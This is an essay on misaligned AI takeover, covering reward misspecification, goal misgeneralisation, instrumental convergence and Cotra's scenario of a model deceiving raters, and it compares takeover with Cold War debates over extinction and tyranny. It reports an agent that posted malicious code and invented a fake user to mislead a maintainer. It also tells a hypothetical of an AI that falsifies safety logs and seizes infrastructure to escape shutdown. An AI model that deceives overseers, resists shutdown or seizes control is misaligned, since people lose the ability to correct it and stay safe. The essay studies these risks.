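# Misaligned AI takeover and the line between extinction and dystopia

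## What a misaligned AI takeover is

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the future, whether suddenly or slowly. An AI system is misaligned if its goals go seriously against what its developers intended. The outcomes of a takeover could vary widely. Everyone might die, or people might live on in comfort with no say in major decisions. The AI systems might build a civilisation that a human visitor would admire, or cover the planet in machinery of no use to anyone.

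People could also lose power through AI without a takeover in this sense. A small group might use obedient AI systems to rule everyone else, which Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes from AI systems seizing power themselves. Misalignment is only one way to lose control of AI, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out in its survey of definitions, although writers on "loss of control" often tie the two closely together.

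Some of the people closest to the technology think a takeover could come soon. Paul Christiano co-created reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. Giving the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported for Forbes Australia. By a takeover Christiano meant that AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, according to the longer account that Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, gives of the lecture. A US president who wanted to stop them would have about as much chance as a private citizen has of stopping the US military. Christiano put the risk at something like a coin flip if development continues as fast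 as possible. (Two months earlier, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, had given 15% over three years for an irreversible loss of control. That figure allowed for every way things might go, including a slowdown, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.)

### How training can leave an AI with the wrong goals

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. The system produces some behaviour, a person or an automatic grader scores it, and a procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many rounds, the system scores well, but not necessarily for the reason the developers intended.

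Training can go wrong when developers reward a stand-in for what they want, and the system learns to score well on it without doing what they wanted. This is usually called reward mis-specification. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects some small examples. Researchers rewarded a simulated agent for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Others wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top at the moment of release. The system learned to stand the red brick on end and then let it fall.

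An AI can learn the wrong goal even when its training score is correct, which is called goal misgeneralisation. For example, an agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned the goal of collecting keys, and in surroundings with plenty of keys it gathered them and ignored the chests. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses the danger of an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal, because it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an agent that was simply incompetent in new surroundings would do limited harm. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines a system as having a misgeneralised goal if it could do what its developers intended, fails to, and behaves consistently with some other goal. By this definition, the system doesn't need to have desires or represent the goal internally.

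A more recent concern is that a model may come to aim at satisfying the grader. A model that knows enough about its situation can predict how the grader will judge an answer and produce whatever will be judged well. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI call such a model a reward-seeker in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They note that partly trained versions of several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting.

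Misalignment comes in degrees, and most of it is far too mild to lead to a takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review, calls an early chatbot misaligned for threatening to blackmail and hack one of its users. Thorstad observes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. A takeover requires a system whose goals give human control so little weight that almost anything else can outweigh it.

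### Why power helps with almost any goal

An AI system with an odd goal may seek control because power would help it achieve that goal. In this debate, power means roughly anything useful to many different agents for many different ends, such as money, computing hardware, energy or staying switched on. An AI system whose goal is to collect keys, for example, will stop collecting them if someone shuts it down or its developers retrain it to dislike keys. So whatever its final goal, an agent that plans well has some reason to avoid shutdown, protect its goals from tampering and gather resources. This pattern is called instrumental convergence.

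Tarsney (2025) makes the idea of instrumental convergence precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He models an agent whose final goals are unknown to an observer as having a random utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1 and is drawn in a way that favours no outcome over any other. The agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Roughly, an instrumental goal is convergent if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. Keeping options open tends to meet this definition. For example, suppose one door leads to outcome A, and a second lets the agent choose later among B, C and D. Ignoring ties, A is the best of the four for only one random agent in four, so the other three choose the second door, whatever the outcomes are.

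The theory has limits. Tarsney proves that in many situations, nobody can rank an agent's options by power without some information about its goals, so the theory predicts nothing in those situations. It is more likely to be informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is the case that matters for a takeover.

Thorstad's deeper objection is that an agent will not necessarily seize power just because power would be useful. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, because those goals also include other people's welfare and the rule of law. Predicting takeover requires showing that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument for a claim that strong. Results from the simple agents with their keys and buckets are weak evidence about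 systems trained on nearly all human knowledge. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already well behind the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The gap Thorstad identifies is real, but the exchange with GPT-4o is weaker evidence that the gap is safe. It records how a model answers a question about ethics, while the worry is about what an agent does when it has a task to finish. In a 2026 safety test that Christiano described in Toronto, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. By Field's account, it then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. Claude could presumably have explained why this was wrong if someone had asked. The episode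 is still very far from the disempowerment of humanity.

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra describes how training an AI could lead it to seize power. A company trains a model called Alex on human ratings across a huge range of tasks, taking only the obvious safety precautions. Alex learns to plan well and to understand how its own training works. Because the raters make systematic mistakes, Alex scores best by always appearing safe and by deceiving them when that raises its score. This does little damage in the laboratory. Then the company puts many copies of Alex to work on science and technology, and the world changes faster than people can follow. At some point, taking permanent control becomes a better way to get high scores, or most other things, than pleasing the raters. If people catch and penalise an early attempt, Alex probably learns to wait for a better opportunity.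 Cotra expects this result if companies race ahead without further precautions, but does not claim that they will.

### Sudden and gradual takeovers

The takeover in Cotra's story is fast, partly to keep the story simple. AI research done by AI could make a real takeover fast. Once AI systems can do all the research, each improvement yields more and better AI researchers, which make the next improvement. Christiano thinks this loop might produce, within six months of full automation, more progress in algorithms than the field has seen since the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. People would then face systems far more capable than themselves before they had learned to control the previous generation. Such a takeover might take a few days, and it would probably involve force or the threat of it.

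In a gradual takeover, companies, ministries and armies hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, because the systems decide faster or more cheaply, until people could not take the decisions back if they tried. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from "passive" loss, in which they do not. A gradual takeover could involve either kind, since a misaligned system could work against its overseers quietly for twenty years. Much of the writing on gradual takeover, under the name of gradual disempowerment, concerns cases in which no AI system ever makes a move anyone would call a seizure of power.

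### Life, control and values

Tarsney lists several reasons to think a successful bid for power by AI would be a catastrophe. The loss of human power might be terrible in itself. Carrying out the AI's final goals might be terrible, as in the stock example of an agent that turns all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. Or the AI might secure its power by killing or enslaving people so that they could never threaten it. A single event could therefore determine who is in control, which values shape the future, and who stays alive.

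Human extinction and the loss of human influence over civilisation are easy to confuse, but they are distinct outcomes. Bales describes how they are linked. Many important decisions now rest with people who care whether humanity continues, so if people lose their influence, humanity loses that safeguard. If everyone dies, human influence ends too. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, and added that even if they did not, it would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

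Suppose a company trains an AI system called Harbour to run container ports and scores it on how much cargo moves on time. Within a few years, copies of Harbour run most of the world's ports, railways and warehouses, along with the factories that make their parts. Inspectors find falsified safety logs and schedule a shutdown. The weekend before the shutdown, the copies lock out their operators and take over the communications networks and drone fleets they already supply, and by Monday no government can stop them.

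That settles who is in control. Suppose Harbour then classes people as a hazard to the timetable, kills them all, and fills the solar system with ports that ship empty containers to one another. Alternatively, suppose it builds the same ports everywhere else but leaves Earth alone, because keeping eight billion people alive takes very few of its resources. People go on living ordinary lives but decide nothing beyond their own towns. Humanity survives only in the second ending, but in both Harbour is in control and the same values rule the solar system.

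In a third ending everyone dies, but training on human writing has left Harbour with some attachment, though a distorted one, to friendship and curiosity, and it fills the solar system with AI minds that have both. No humans survive, as in the first ending, but the future is shaped by quite different values. Who is in control can also change while the goal stays the same. If the shutdown had succeeded, the company's chief executive might have used an obedient Harbour to conquer the world and make freight punctual. A human would then be in charge, pursuing the same worthless goal.

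An AI's values matter so much because they may be permanent. Harbour, whose goal is to move cargo, has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, since it would move less cargo afterwards. If nobody is left who could overrule it, the values in place at the takeover may last forever, which is called lock-in. Some writers divide the possible outcomes of nuclear war into catastrophes that end humanity and those that leave it alive under bad rule. The same division would put Harbour's first and third endings in one group, although the values in control are quite different.

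### The impartial view and its rivals

How bad each ending is depends on whose welfare counts and how much. On the impartial view, the welfare of all beings counts equally, wherever and whenever they live. Someone born ten thousand years from now matters as much as someone alive today, and so does an AI system if it is a moral patient, meaning a being whose welfare or interests matter for their own sake.

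If more good lives also make for a better world, then most of what matters lies in the far future, mainly because space has room for so many people. The Milky Way contains at least a hundred billion stars. If one in a hundred supported as many people as Earth does now, a billion times Earth's current population would be alive at any one time, and many stars will shine for billions more years. In Cotra's scenario, AI-driven research produces self-replicating space probes and the other technology for a galaxy-scale civilisation within a few years. On these population numbers, making the settled galaxy one percent better would be worth as much as ten million present-day Earths. The numbers are only illustrative, but the conclusion would hold unless they were wrong by an enormous factor. Someone who reasons this way will regard eight billion deaths as a horror and still think that most of what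 is at stake depends on who settles space and what they value.

Many people reject this, including some philosophers. Thorstad cites Jan Narveson and Johann Frick as defending the view that improving the lives of individuals who would otherwise not exist does not make the world better. If they are right, the billion Earths add little or nothing to the case for making sure that somebody settles them. (Thorstad also lists reasons an impartial thinker could accept for doubting that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. Our descendants might suffer, or whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous.) Other people hold that we owe more to our children, our fellow citizens or our own species than to strangers in distant galaxies. All of these views give people now alive a larger share of the total value at stake. In both of Harbour's first two endings, the same ports fill the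 solar system, but eight billion people are dead in one and alive in the other. For someone who holds one of these views, that difference may be most of what matters.

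## How nuclear risk came to be divided into extinction and tyranny

In the 1950s, many people in the West feared that a war with hydrogen bombs might kill everyone. They also feared that a country that gave up its bombs to avoid such a war might end up under Soviet rule. Whether to disarm seemed to depend on which would be worse, so writers began to compare human extinction with life under tyranny. People continued to divide catastrophes this way after the Soviet Union collapsed.

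### Better red than dead

Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher who had lived through Nazi rule with his Jewish wife, thought the bomb and totalitarian rule were equally grave dangers. The bomb could end human existence, and totalitarian rule, whether Nazi or Soviet, would take away everything that made existence worth having. In *The Future of Mankind* (1958), Jaspers rejected any bargain that traded freedom for safety from the bomb, as Bousquet explains in *Nuclear existentialism* (2024). Jaspers thought that to be human was to be free, and that a free person can risk death for the sake of a life worth living. He applied this to "all life" as well as to single lives.

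In 1958 the British philosopher and campaigner Bertrand Russell wrote that if Communist domination and human extinction were the only options left, domination would be the lesser evil. The American magazine Christianity Today (1958) attributed this view to "topflight emotionalism" that amounted to siding with Moscow. "Better red than dead" became the slogan for Russell's position, while anti-communists preferred "better dead than red". The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which Russell had helped to found, adopted the first slogan.

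Russell (1961) argued in *Has Man a Future?* that people had in time "reformed or swept away" all of history's many dreadful tyrannies. Even if Communism was as bad as its worst enemies said, the grandchildren of the people it conquered could still improve it or get rid of it, but no one could undo extinction. He made the same argument to any Communist who would rather end the species than see the West win. He also pointed out that a nuclear war would kill huge numbers of people in India and Africa who had no part in the quarrel, and he denied that disliking Communism gave any country the right to kill them.

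Sidney Hook, an American philosopher, argued with Russell about this in the *New Leader*, a political magazine, through the spring and summer of 1958. The exchange ended with Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats", according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 84936* (2004), an entry in the catalogue of Russell's letters. Hook (1962) still called it "patently absurd" to think that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender, since it was avoiding both. He thought the balance of terror could last until all sides disarmed under proper controls. He also considered it dogmatic to predict that a nuclear war would kill everyone, and he doubted that people could ever overthrow a tyranny that had the world's only nuclear weapons.

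Hook and Russell disagreed mostly about facts. Russell's conclusion is hard to resist if a war would kill everyone, tyrannies eventually pass, and there was no third option. Jaspers's disagreement with Russell was more fundamental, because someone could accept all three claims and still side with Jaspers. They would only have to believe that a species that gives up its freedom in order to survive has already lost what mattered.

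### Why the death of everyone is a separate matter

In Russell's argument, extinction differs in kind from a very large number of deaths. The British philosopher Derek Parfit explained the difference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He expected most people to see the biggest gap between peace and the first war, but he thought the gap between the two wars was far bigger. The 1% who survive the first war, roughly fifty million people in 1984, would be enough to start again, and Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If they die too, everything their descendants would have done is lost.

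Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations, had reached a similar conclusion by thinking about how people cope with dying. Bousquet recounts that Morgenthau saw two main consolations for people without religious faith. They could choose to die for a cause, or expect others to remember them and carry on their work. Nuclear war would take away both, because it would leave no cause to serve and nobody to remember. Morgenthau greatly admired Jaspers's book, but his own argument is a serious problem for the idea of staking all life on freedom, because a soldier who dies for a free country leaves it to somebody, and nuclear war would leave nobody. Jonathan Schell (1982), an American journalist, wrote that nuclear weapons grew out of history, "yet they threaten to end history".

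A Soviet false alarm in 1983 is an example of how a decision about survival was made in practice. On 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, and partly because ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds and registered it as the flare of rocket engines.

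Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and nobody knows whether the Soviet leadership would have fired if he had reported a real attack. But a mistake could have killed a very large number of people, perhaps everyone. An American officer in his position would have had the same reason to get it right, whatever either thought about Communism.

### Four assumptions behind the division

Dividing the possible disasters into extinction and tyranny made sense for nuclear war. It seemed that bombs had no goals, that human extinction would leave no rival civilisation behind, that any tyrant would be human and mortal, and that extinction and tyranny were alternatives, so avoiding one might mean risking the other.

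The claim that a bomb has no goals fits nuclear war well. Fallout and cold might kill people who survived the explosions, but they could not search for survivors or adapt to their shelters. The people who fired the missiles would have had goals, but the war would probably stop them from achieving those. Günther Anders, another German philosopher who wrote about the bomb, argued that it was not even a means, because its effects would overwhelm any end it was supposed to serve. The nearest thing to an exception was the "doomsday machine", a device for killing everyone on Earth, though it too would have no plans for what came afterwards. The American strategist Herman Kahn thought he could almost certainly invent one, and Russell expected that some nation of fanatics would use one if it was about to lose a war.

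A misaligned AI system takes power to carry out its plans, and it can adapt to the people who try to stop it. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an excerpt from his book on existential risk, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that such a system would hide its intentions until people could no longer resist. Petrov's satellites were merely faulty, so he could catch the error by asking whether the data made sense. A misaligned AI running the same satellites might have worked out beforehand what data would convince him.

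If a nuclear war killed everyone, another species might evolve intelligence after many millions of years, or aliens might arrive, but strategists in 1958 didn't have to worry about another civilisation immediately taking humanity's place. This is why Russell could say that neither Communism nor anti-Communism "can be built upon a world of corpses". An AI civilisation can be built after everyone is dead, and in two of the three endings to the Harbour story, one is active across the solar system. AI also changes Morgenthau's point about memory, because the machines might keep a copy of every book that people ever wrote, though that would be little comfort if none of them cared about the contents.

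Russell's optimism rested on tyrants being mortal, and even for the nuclear case that basis was weaker than he made it sound. Past tyrannies had enemies abroad, and Hook observed that under Hitler there were still countries that were free or hostile to him. A Communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons would have no such enemies, and it could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered a resistance movement. Hook expected the fighters' neighbours to beg them to give themselves up and save the children, using the same arguments that had persuaded everyone to disarm.

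Jaspers had seen this problem years before. In a passage from *The Question of German Guilt* quoted in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, he imagined the English-speaking democracies falling to dictatorship from within, with no one left outside to liberate them. He granted that nobody can enslave humanity for ever, but added that this would be "a very distant" comfort. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 supports Russell, but it is only weak evidence about a worldwide tyranny, because the Soviet Union always had rich and well-armed rivals.

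Even Hook's worldwide dictatorship would have been run by people who grow old, and a dictator's successor may be milder, as Stalin's was. An AI system doesn't need a successor. In the chapter on AI that *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces, Ord says such systems have "effective immortality" because they can keep backup copies of themselves and turn captured computers into more copies. It is hard to know how permanent AI rule would be, but people could not count on outliving the ruler.

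For a Western government in 1958, extinction and tyranny looked like alternatives, since keeping the bomb seemed to raise the risk of extinction and giving it up seemed to raise the risk of tyranny. But many people denied that these were the only choices. The theologian Father Murray, as *Great Debate* reports, called "universal atomic death or complete surrender to Communism" a false dilemma and wanted people to work on ways to keep a nuclear war limited. The two disasters could also happen together. Hook warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead", and Russell thought that the best imaginable result of a nuclear war was a set of harsh despotisms rationing the necessities of life.

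With an AI takeover, most of the trade-off disappears. Extinction and a life without control are two possible results of the same event, so whatever makes the event less likely reduces the risk of both. If the inspectors in the Harbour story had found the falsified logs five years earlier, one shutdown order might have saved people from both extermination and subjection. A trade-off between AI takeover and human tyranny may replace the old one. A world government able to stop anyone anywhere from building dangerous AI would need extensive surveillance and force, and could use them for other purposes. This seems similar to the choice Russell and Hook argued over, except that the danger weighed against tyranny is now AI takeover instead of nuclear war, and a takeover may or may not kill people.

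### From nuclear ethics to existential risk

For decades, philosophers discussed the end of humanity "under the banner of nuclear war", as Ord puts it in *The precipice* (2020), without calling it existential risk. The discussion faded when the Cold War ended. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, revived it with a much longer list of dangers. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

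Both of the Cold War's fears fit this definition, with death in the first half and at least some kinds of tyranny in the second. The word "permanently" excludes tyrannies from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom therefore classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as an "endurable" risk, horrible as it would be. Russell had used the possibility of recovery as an argument for preferring tyranny to extinction. Bostrom made it part of the definition, so a tyranny that never ended would belong in the same category as extinction.

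Bostrom then sorted existential risks into four classes. Three of them refer to "posthumanity", which is roughly a civilisation with abilities far beyond today's.

| Class | What happens | Some of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Nuclear holocaust, an engineered virus, badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | A collapse with no recovery, a world government that stops technological progress |
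| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but only in a very narrow form of what is possible and desirable | Flawed superintelligence, a repressive world regime |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value | Evolution that wears away our core values |

Bostrom lists failed superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people and with the wrong goals, under both bangs and shrieks. In the bangs example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The shrieks entry is a single sentence about a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues the faulty goals it was given. The superintelligence in the bangs example seems to fit that description too.

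Nuclear war and tyranny also fall into more than one class, but the reasons are easy to see. A nuclear war is a bang if it kills everyone and a crunch if the survivors never rebuild. A repressive world government is a crunch if it prevents posthumanity, and a shriek if it controls a posthuman world and realises very little of the good that world could contain. Bostrom gives no similar rule for superintelligence, and his definitions don't separate bangs from shrieks by whether everyone dies. A bang requires the end of Earth-originating intelligent life, but in the example a superintelligence from Earth still exists and is still calculating. On a strict reading, then, the example is a bang only if such a machine doesn't count as intelligent life. The definition of a shriek doesn't require any human to be alive.

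A gradual takeover could even count as a whimper, and the same basic failure would then belong in three of the four classes. In 2002 this overlap was a minor flaw in a speculative list. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, just behind the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) offers a simpler scheme that sorts existential catastrophes by what they lock in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord illustrated collapse with people who have to live as foragers for ever in a ruined environment. His example of dystopia, "a world in chains" in which a totalitarian regime has taken over the globe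 and enslaved people, closely resembles the tyranny Jaspers and Hook wrote about.

But not all of Ord's dystopias need a tyrant. According to an EA Forum entry, he divides them by how many of their inhabitants want them. Some do in an enforced dystopia, such as Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Most do in a desired dystopia, and nobody does in an undesired one. A gradual AI takeover could produce the undesired kind if every company and ministry had a good reason for each decision it handed to AI, but nobody wanted the result.

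Ord does not put AI takeover under any one of his three headings. He writes in the AI chapter that it "needn't involve the extinction of humanity" but could easily be an existential catastrophe anyway, because humanity would have permanently lost control of its future. With luck the outcome might be decent, and without it there might be a permanent dystopia. Under Ord's scheme, then, whether a misaligned AI takeover counts as extinction or dystopia depends on whether anyone survives. If everyone is dead, it counts as extinction, whatever the machines do afterwards.

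More recent work on extinction has kept the division. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, counts irrecoverable collapse and "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios" as existential risks alongside extinction, but covers only the scenarios that bear on extinction. This limit is sensible for a review that also has to cover asteroids and pandemics. However, it excludes a takeover with no prospect of killing everyone, even if people never made another important decision.

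## What counts as extinction and as existential catastrophe

In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns sees no clear agreement among philosophers on what the word means. This hardly matters for nuclear war, because if everyone died, humanity would be extinct on any sensible definition. But an AI takeover that killed every person would leave AI systems behind, so whether humanity was extinct would depend on whether those systems count as part of it.

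### From the human species to intelligent, sentient life

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves gives two reasons for rejecting this definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). The first is that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. Only an early extinction is worth planning against, so the definition needs the word "premature".

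Second, from an impartial point of view the species is the wrong thing to track. If our descendants evolved until biologists classed them as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but that need not be bad. Greaves thinks the same could be true if AI replaced us, as long as it had intelligence and a high degree of sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad), the two features that make humans special among the animals on Earth.

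Where people live doesn't matter either. If Earth became uninhabitable but people were thriving on other planets, that would not be an existential catastrophe. But a civilisation of unrelated aliens in another galaxy would not make up for the end of life from Earth, because Greaves wants to measure the amount of value lost, not its share of the universe's total. She settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

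Even this definition can give the wrong answer about AI. In a footnote that credits a discussion with Adam Bales, Greaves points out that a takeover by AI systems that feel nothing need not be an existential catastrophe, even if all humans die. The AI systems might go on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Suppose that Harbour, the port-running AI, has no feelings but finds that conscious dock workers who enjoy their work load ships faster. It might fill the galaxy with trillions of them. This is far-fetched, but the definition mentions sentience only because sentient beings can have good lives, and these workers would have them.

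### From extinction to lost value

A larger problem is that some disasters seem about as bad as extinction without causing it. Greaves's examples are a war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level forever, a permanent worldwide tyranny, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support. She therefore defines an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, where "humanity" means Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The value of that future is whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. A "large fraction" might be 90%, though Greaves thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

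The benchmark works only for people who think extinction would be terrible, and others would need a different one. If extinction would lose nothing, a large fraction of that loss is also nothing, so even a trivial harm would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that some people do not think extinction would be terrible, for example because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or because of what humans do to other animals.

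The definition also depends on how things actually turn out. Suppose you help someone across the road. This slightly changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, and a century later one of the people born as a result sets up a permanent tyranny. Under the definition, helping was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not absurd. The possibility of tyranny gives nobody a reason to stop helping people across roads, since refusing to help was just as likely to lead to it.

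One way to avoid the result would be to count only the harm contained in the event itself. But that would exclude extinction too, because most of what makes extinction so bad, on this way of thinking, is the missing future afterwards. Greaves turns instead to expected value, which is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, added up over all of them. If there is a 60% chance of a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing, the expected value is 60. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

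E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

Here V is value, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is the large fraction, say 0.9. The left side is the expected value that C destroys, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy.

The word "given" is harder to define than it looks. Greaves tests it on a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and powerful AI makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. It would be natural to call the takeover a catastrophe if people's estimate of the future's value fell after it happened. But these people's estimates never fall far enough, because they don't know that the regime is permanent. (Extinction would fail this test as well, since there would be nobody left to revise an estimate.)

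Another option is to condition on C, which means asking what someone would expect if they learned that C had happened. This fails for a different reason. If the people discovered the truth about the regime, learning of that discovery would make anyone much more pessimistic, so the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe even though the damage was done years earlier.

Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which roughly means asking what an event would cause rather than what it would be evidence for. A falling barometer, for example, is evidence of a storm but does not cause one. Likewise, discovering the lock-in does not cause it, so the takeover counts as a catastrophe but the discovery does not. This matters for AI because a misaligned system might make itself impossible to remove months before anyone notices. On Greaves's definition, the catastrophe would have happened when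 people could no longer remove it.

Greaves also considers using objective chances, such as the real chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy put at between one in three and even. An existential catastrophe would then be a large fall in the real chance of a good future, whether or not anyone knew about it. But this requires choosing a level of description, since the chances might differ between chemistry, psychology and political science. She thinks the approach could work but finds it unhelpfully complicated.

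### What "potential" adds

Most writers on existential risk define it by lost potential. Bostrom's definition does so in part, and Ord's is simply "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

Potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects that hardly anything makes a good future strictly impossible. She imagines a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. Suppose the best future is worth 100, as before, and life under the dictatorship is worth nothing. The best possible future is still worth 100 after the dictatorship takes power, so on this reading no potential is lost, even though the expected value has dropped from 60 to 1.

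Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves thinks this definition excludes too much, since many of the disasters people worry about, including permanent tyranny, are disasters because people will not act as well as they could. The remaining option is to define potential as expected value, but then she would rather just say "expected value".

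Greaves prefers to define existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She adds "permanent" to exclude cases like one in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and then dies, and the world returns to normal by 2200. With enough victims, the loss could be as large as that from extinction. But none of the real dangers looks like this, and she wants the definition to focus attention on those dangers.

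### Torres's kinds of extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres worries that broad definitions leave out the people who are alive now. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, replied that humanity could go extinct in at least six ways, three of which matter here:

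- Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever.
- Final extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction: humanity has successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Suppose a misaligned AI kills everyone and then makes paperclips forever. Torres classifies this as terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI is a successor. It is also normative extinction, because the successor does nothing of value.

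Torres thinks that many people who warn about AI and extinction only want to avoid the final and normative kinds. Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that a superintelligence that exterminated our species would itself be humanity if "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life. So two people might agree that human extinction should be avoided while one is trying to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it. For this reason, Torres (2025) argues in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that the statement "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains it.

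Torres is right that the word is ambiguous, and some people do welcome replacement. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Torres quotes, cheerfully expected this to be the human race's last century. But using a broad definition doesn't make someone indifferent to people. Greaves says that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view, but she could still think it monstrous to kill eight billion people. Torres accepts that someone with a broad definition could call the killing a horrible catastrophe, though more like genocide than the murder of everyone.

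Torres also separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. If a superintelligence used honest arguments to convince everyone to stop having children, and the last human died peacefully 120 years later, there would be nothing bad about this extinction on such views. Torres largely agrees. On further-loss views, the absence of later generations is a separate loss, and it might be far worse than billions of violent deaths. People on both sides would condemn a takeover that killed everyone, but only those who care about what comes afterwards have a reason to ask whether the machines are happy.

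### Five cases

The definitions come apart on quite simple cases. Consider these five:

- Unfeeling machines: AI systems kill everyone and spread through the galaxy. They feel nothing and create nothing that feels.
- Happy machines: AI systems kill everyone and spread through the galaxy, living rich and happy lives.
- Reserve: AI systems keep a few million people in a reserve on Earth and fill the rest of the galaxy with unfeeling machinery.
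- Comfort without control: AI systems look after people on thousands of planets. The people live well but decide nothing important.
- Pandemic: a virus kills every human before anyone has built an AI system that can maintain itself.

The table gives the verdicts on the impartial view, assuming also that more good lives make for a better world.

| Case | Human species extinct? | Earth-originating intelligent life extinct? | Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life extinct? | Most expected value permanently lost? | Torres's kind |
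|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfeeling machines | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Terminal and normative |
| Happy machines | Yes | No | No | Not if the machines' lives are good enough | Terminal |
| Reserve | No | No | No | Yes | None |
| Comfort without control | No | No | No | Only if self-government is worth a great deal | None |
| Pandemic | Yes | Yes, unless another species evolves similar intelligence | Yes, unless another species evolves similar intelligence | Yes, unless a replacement is likely and would do about as well | Terminal and final |

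The lost-value and lost-expected-value definitions classify these cases the same way, because the outcome of each case is given. The lost-potential definition does too, if potential means expected value.

Humans survive in the reserve but not in the scenario with unfeeling machines. Yet on the impartial view the two outcomes have almost the same expected value, because a few million lives are a tiny part of what a galaxy could hold. Someone who rejects that view might see a much bigger difference.

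The hardest case to classify is one in which people live comfortably but have lost control. If only welfare matters, they may have lost very little. But Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could also make an event an existential catastrophe. Someone who agrees with Jaspers that freedom is what makes human life worth having would probably consider this loss large enough.

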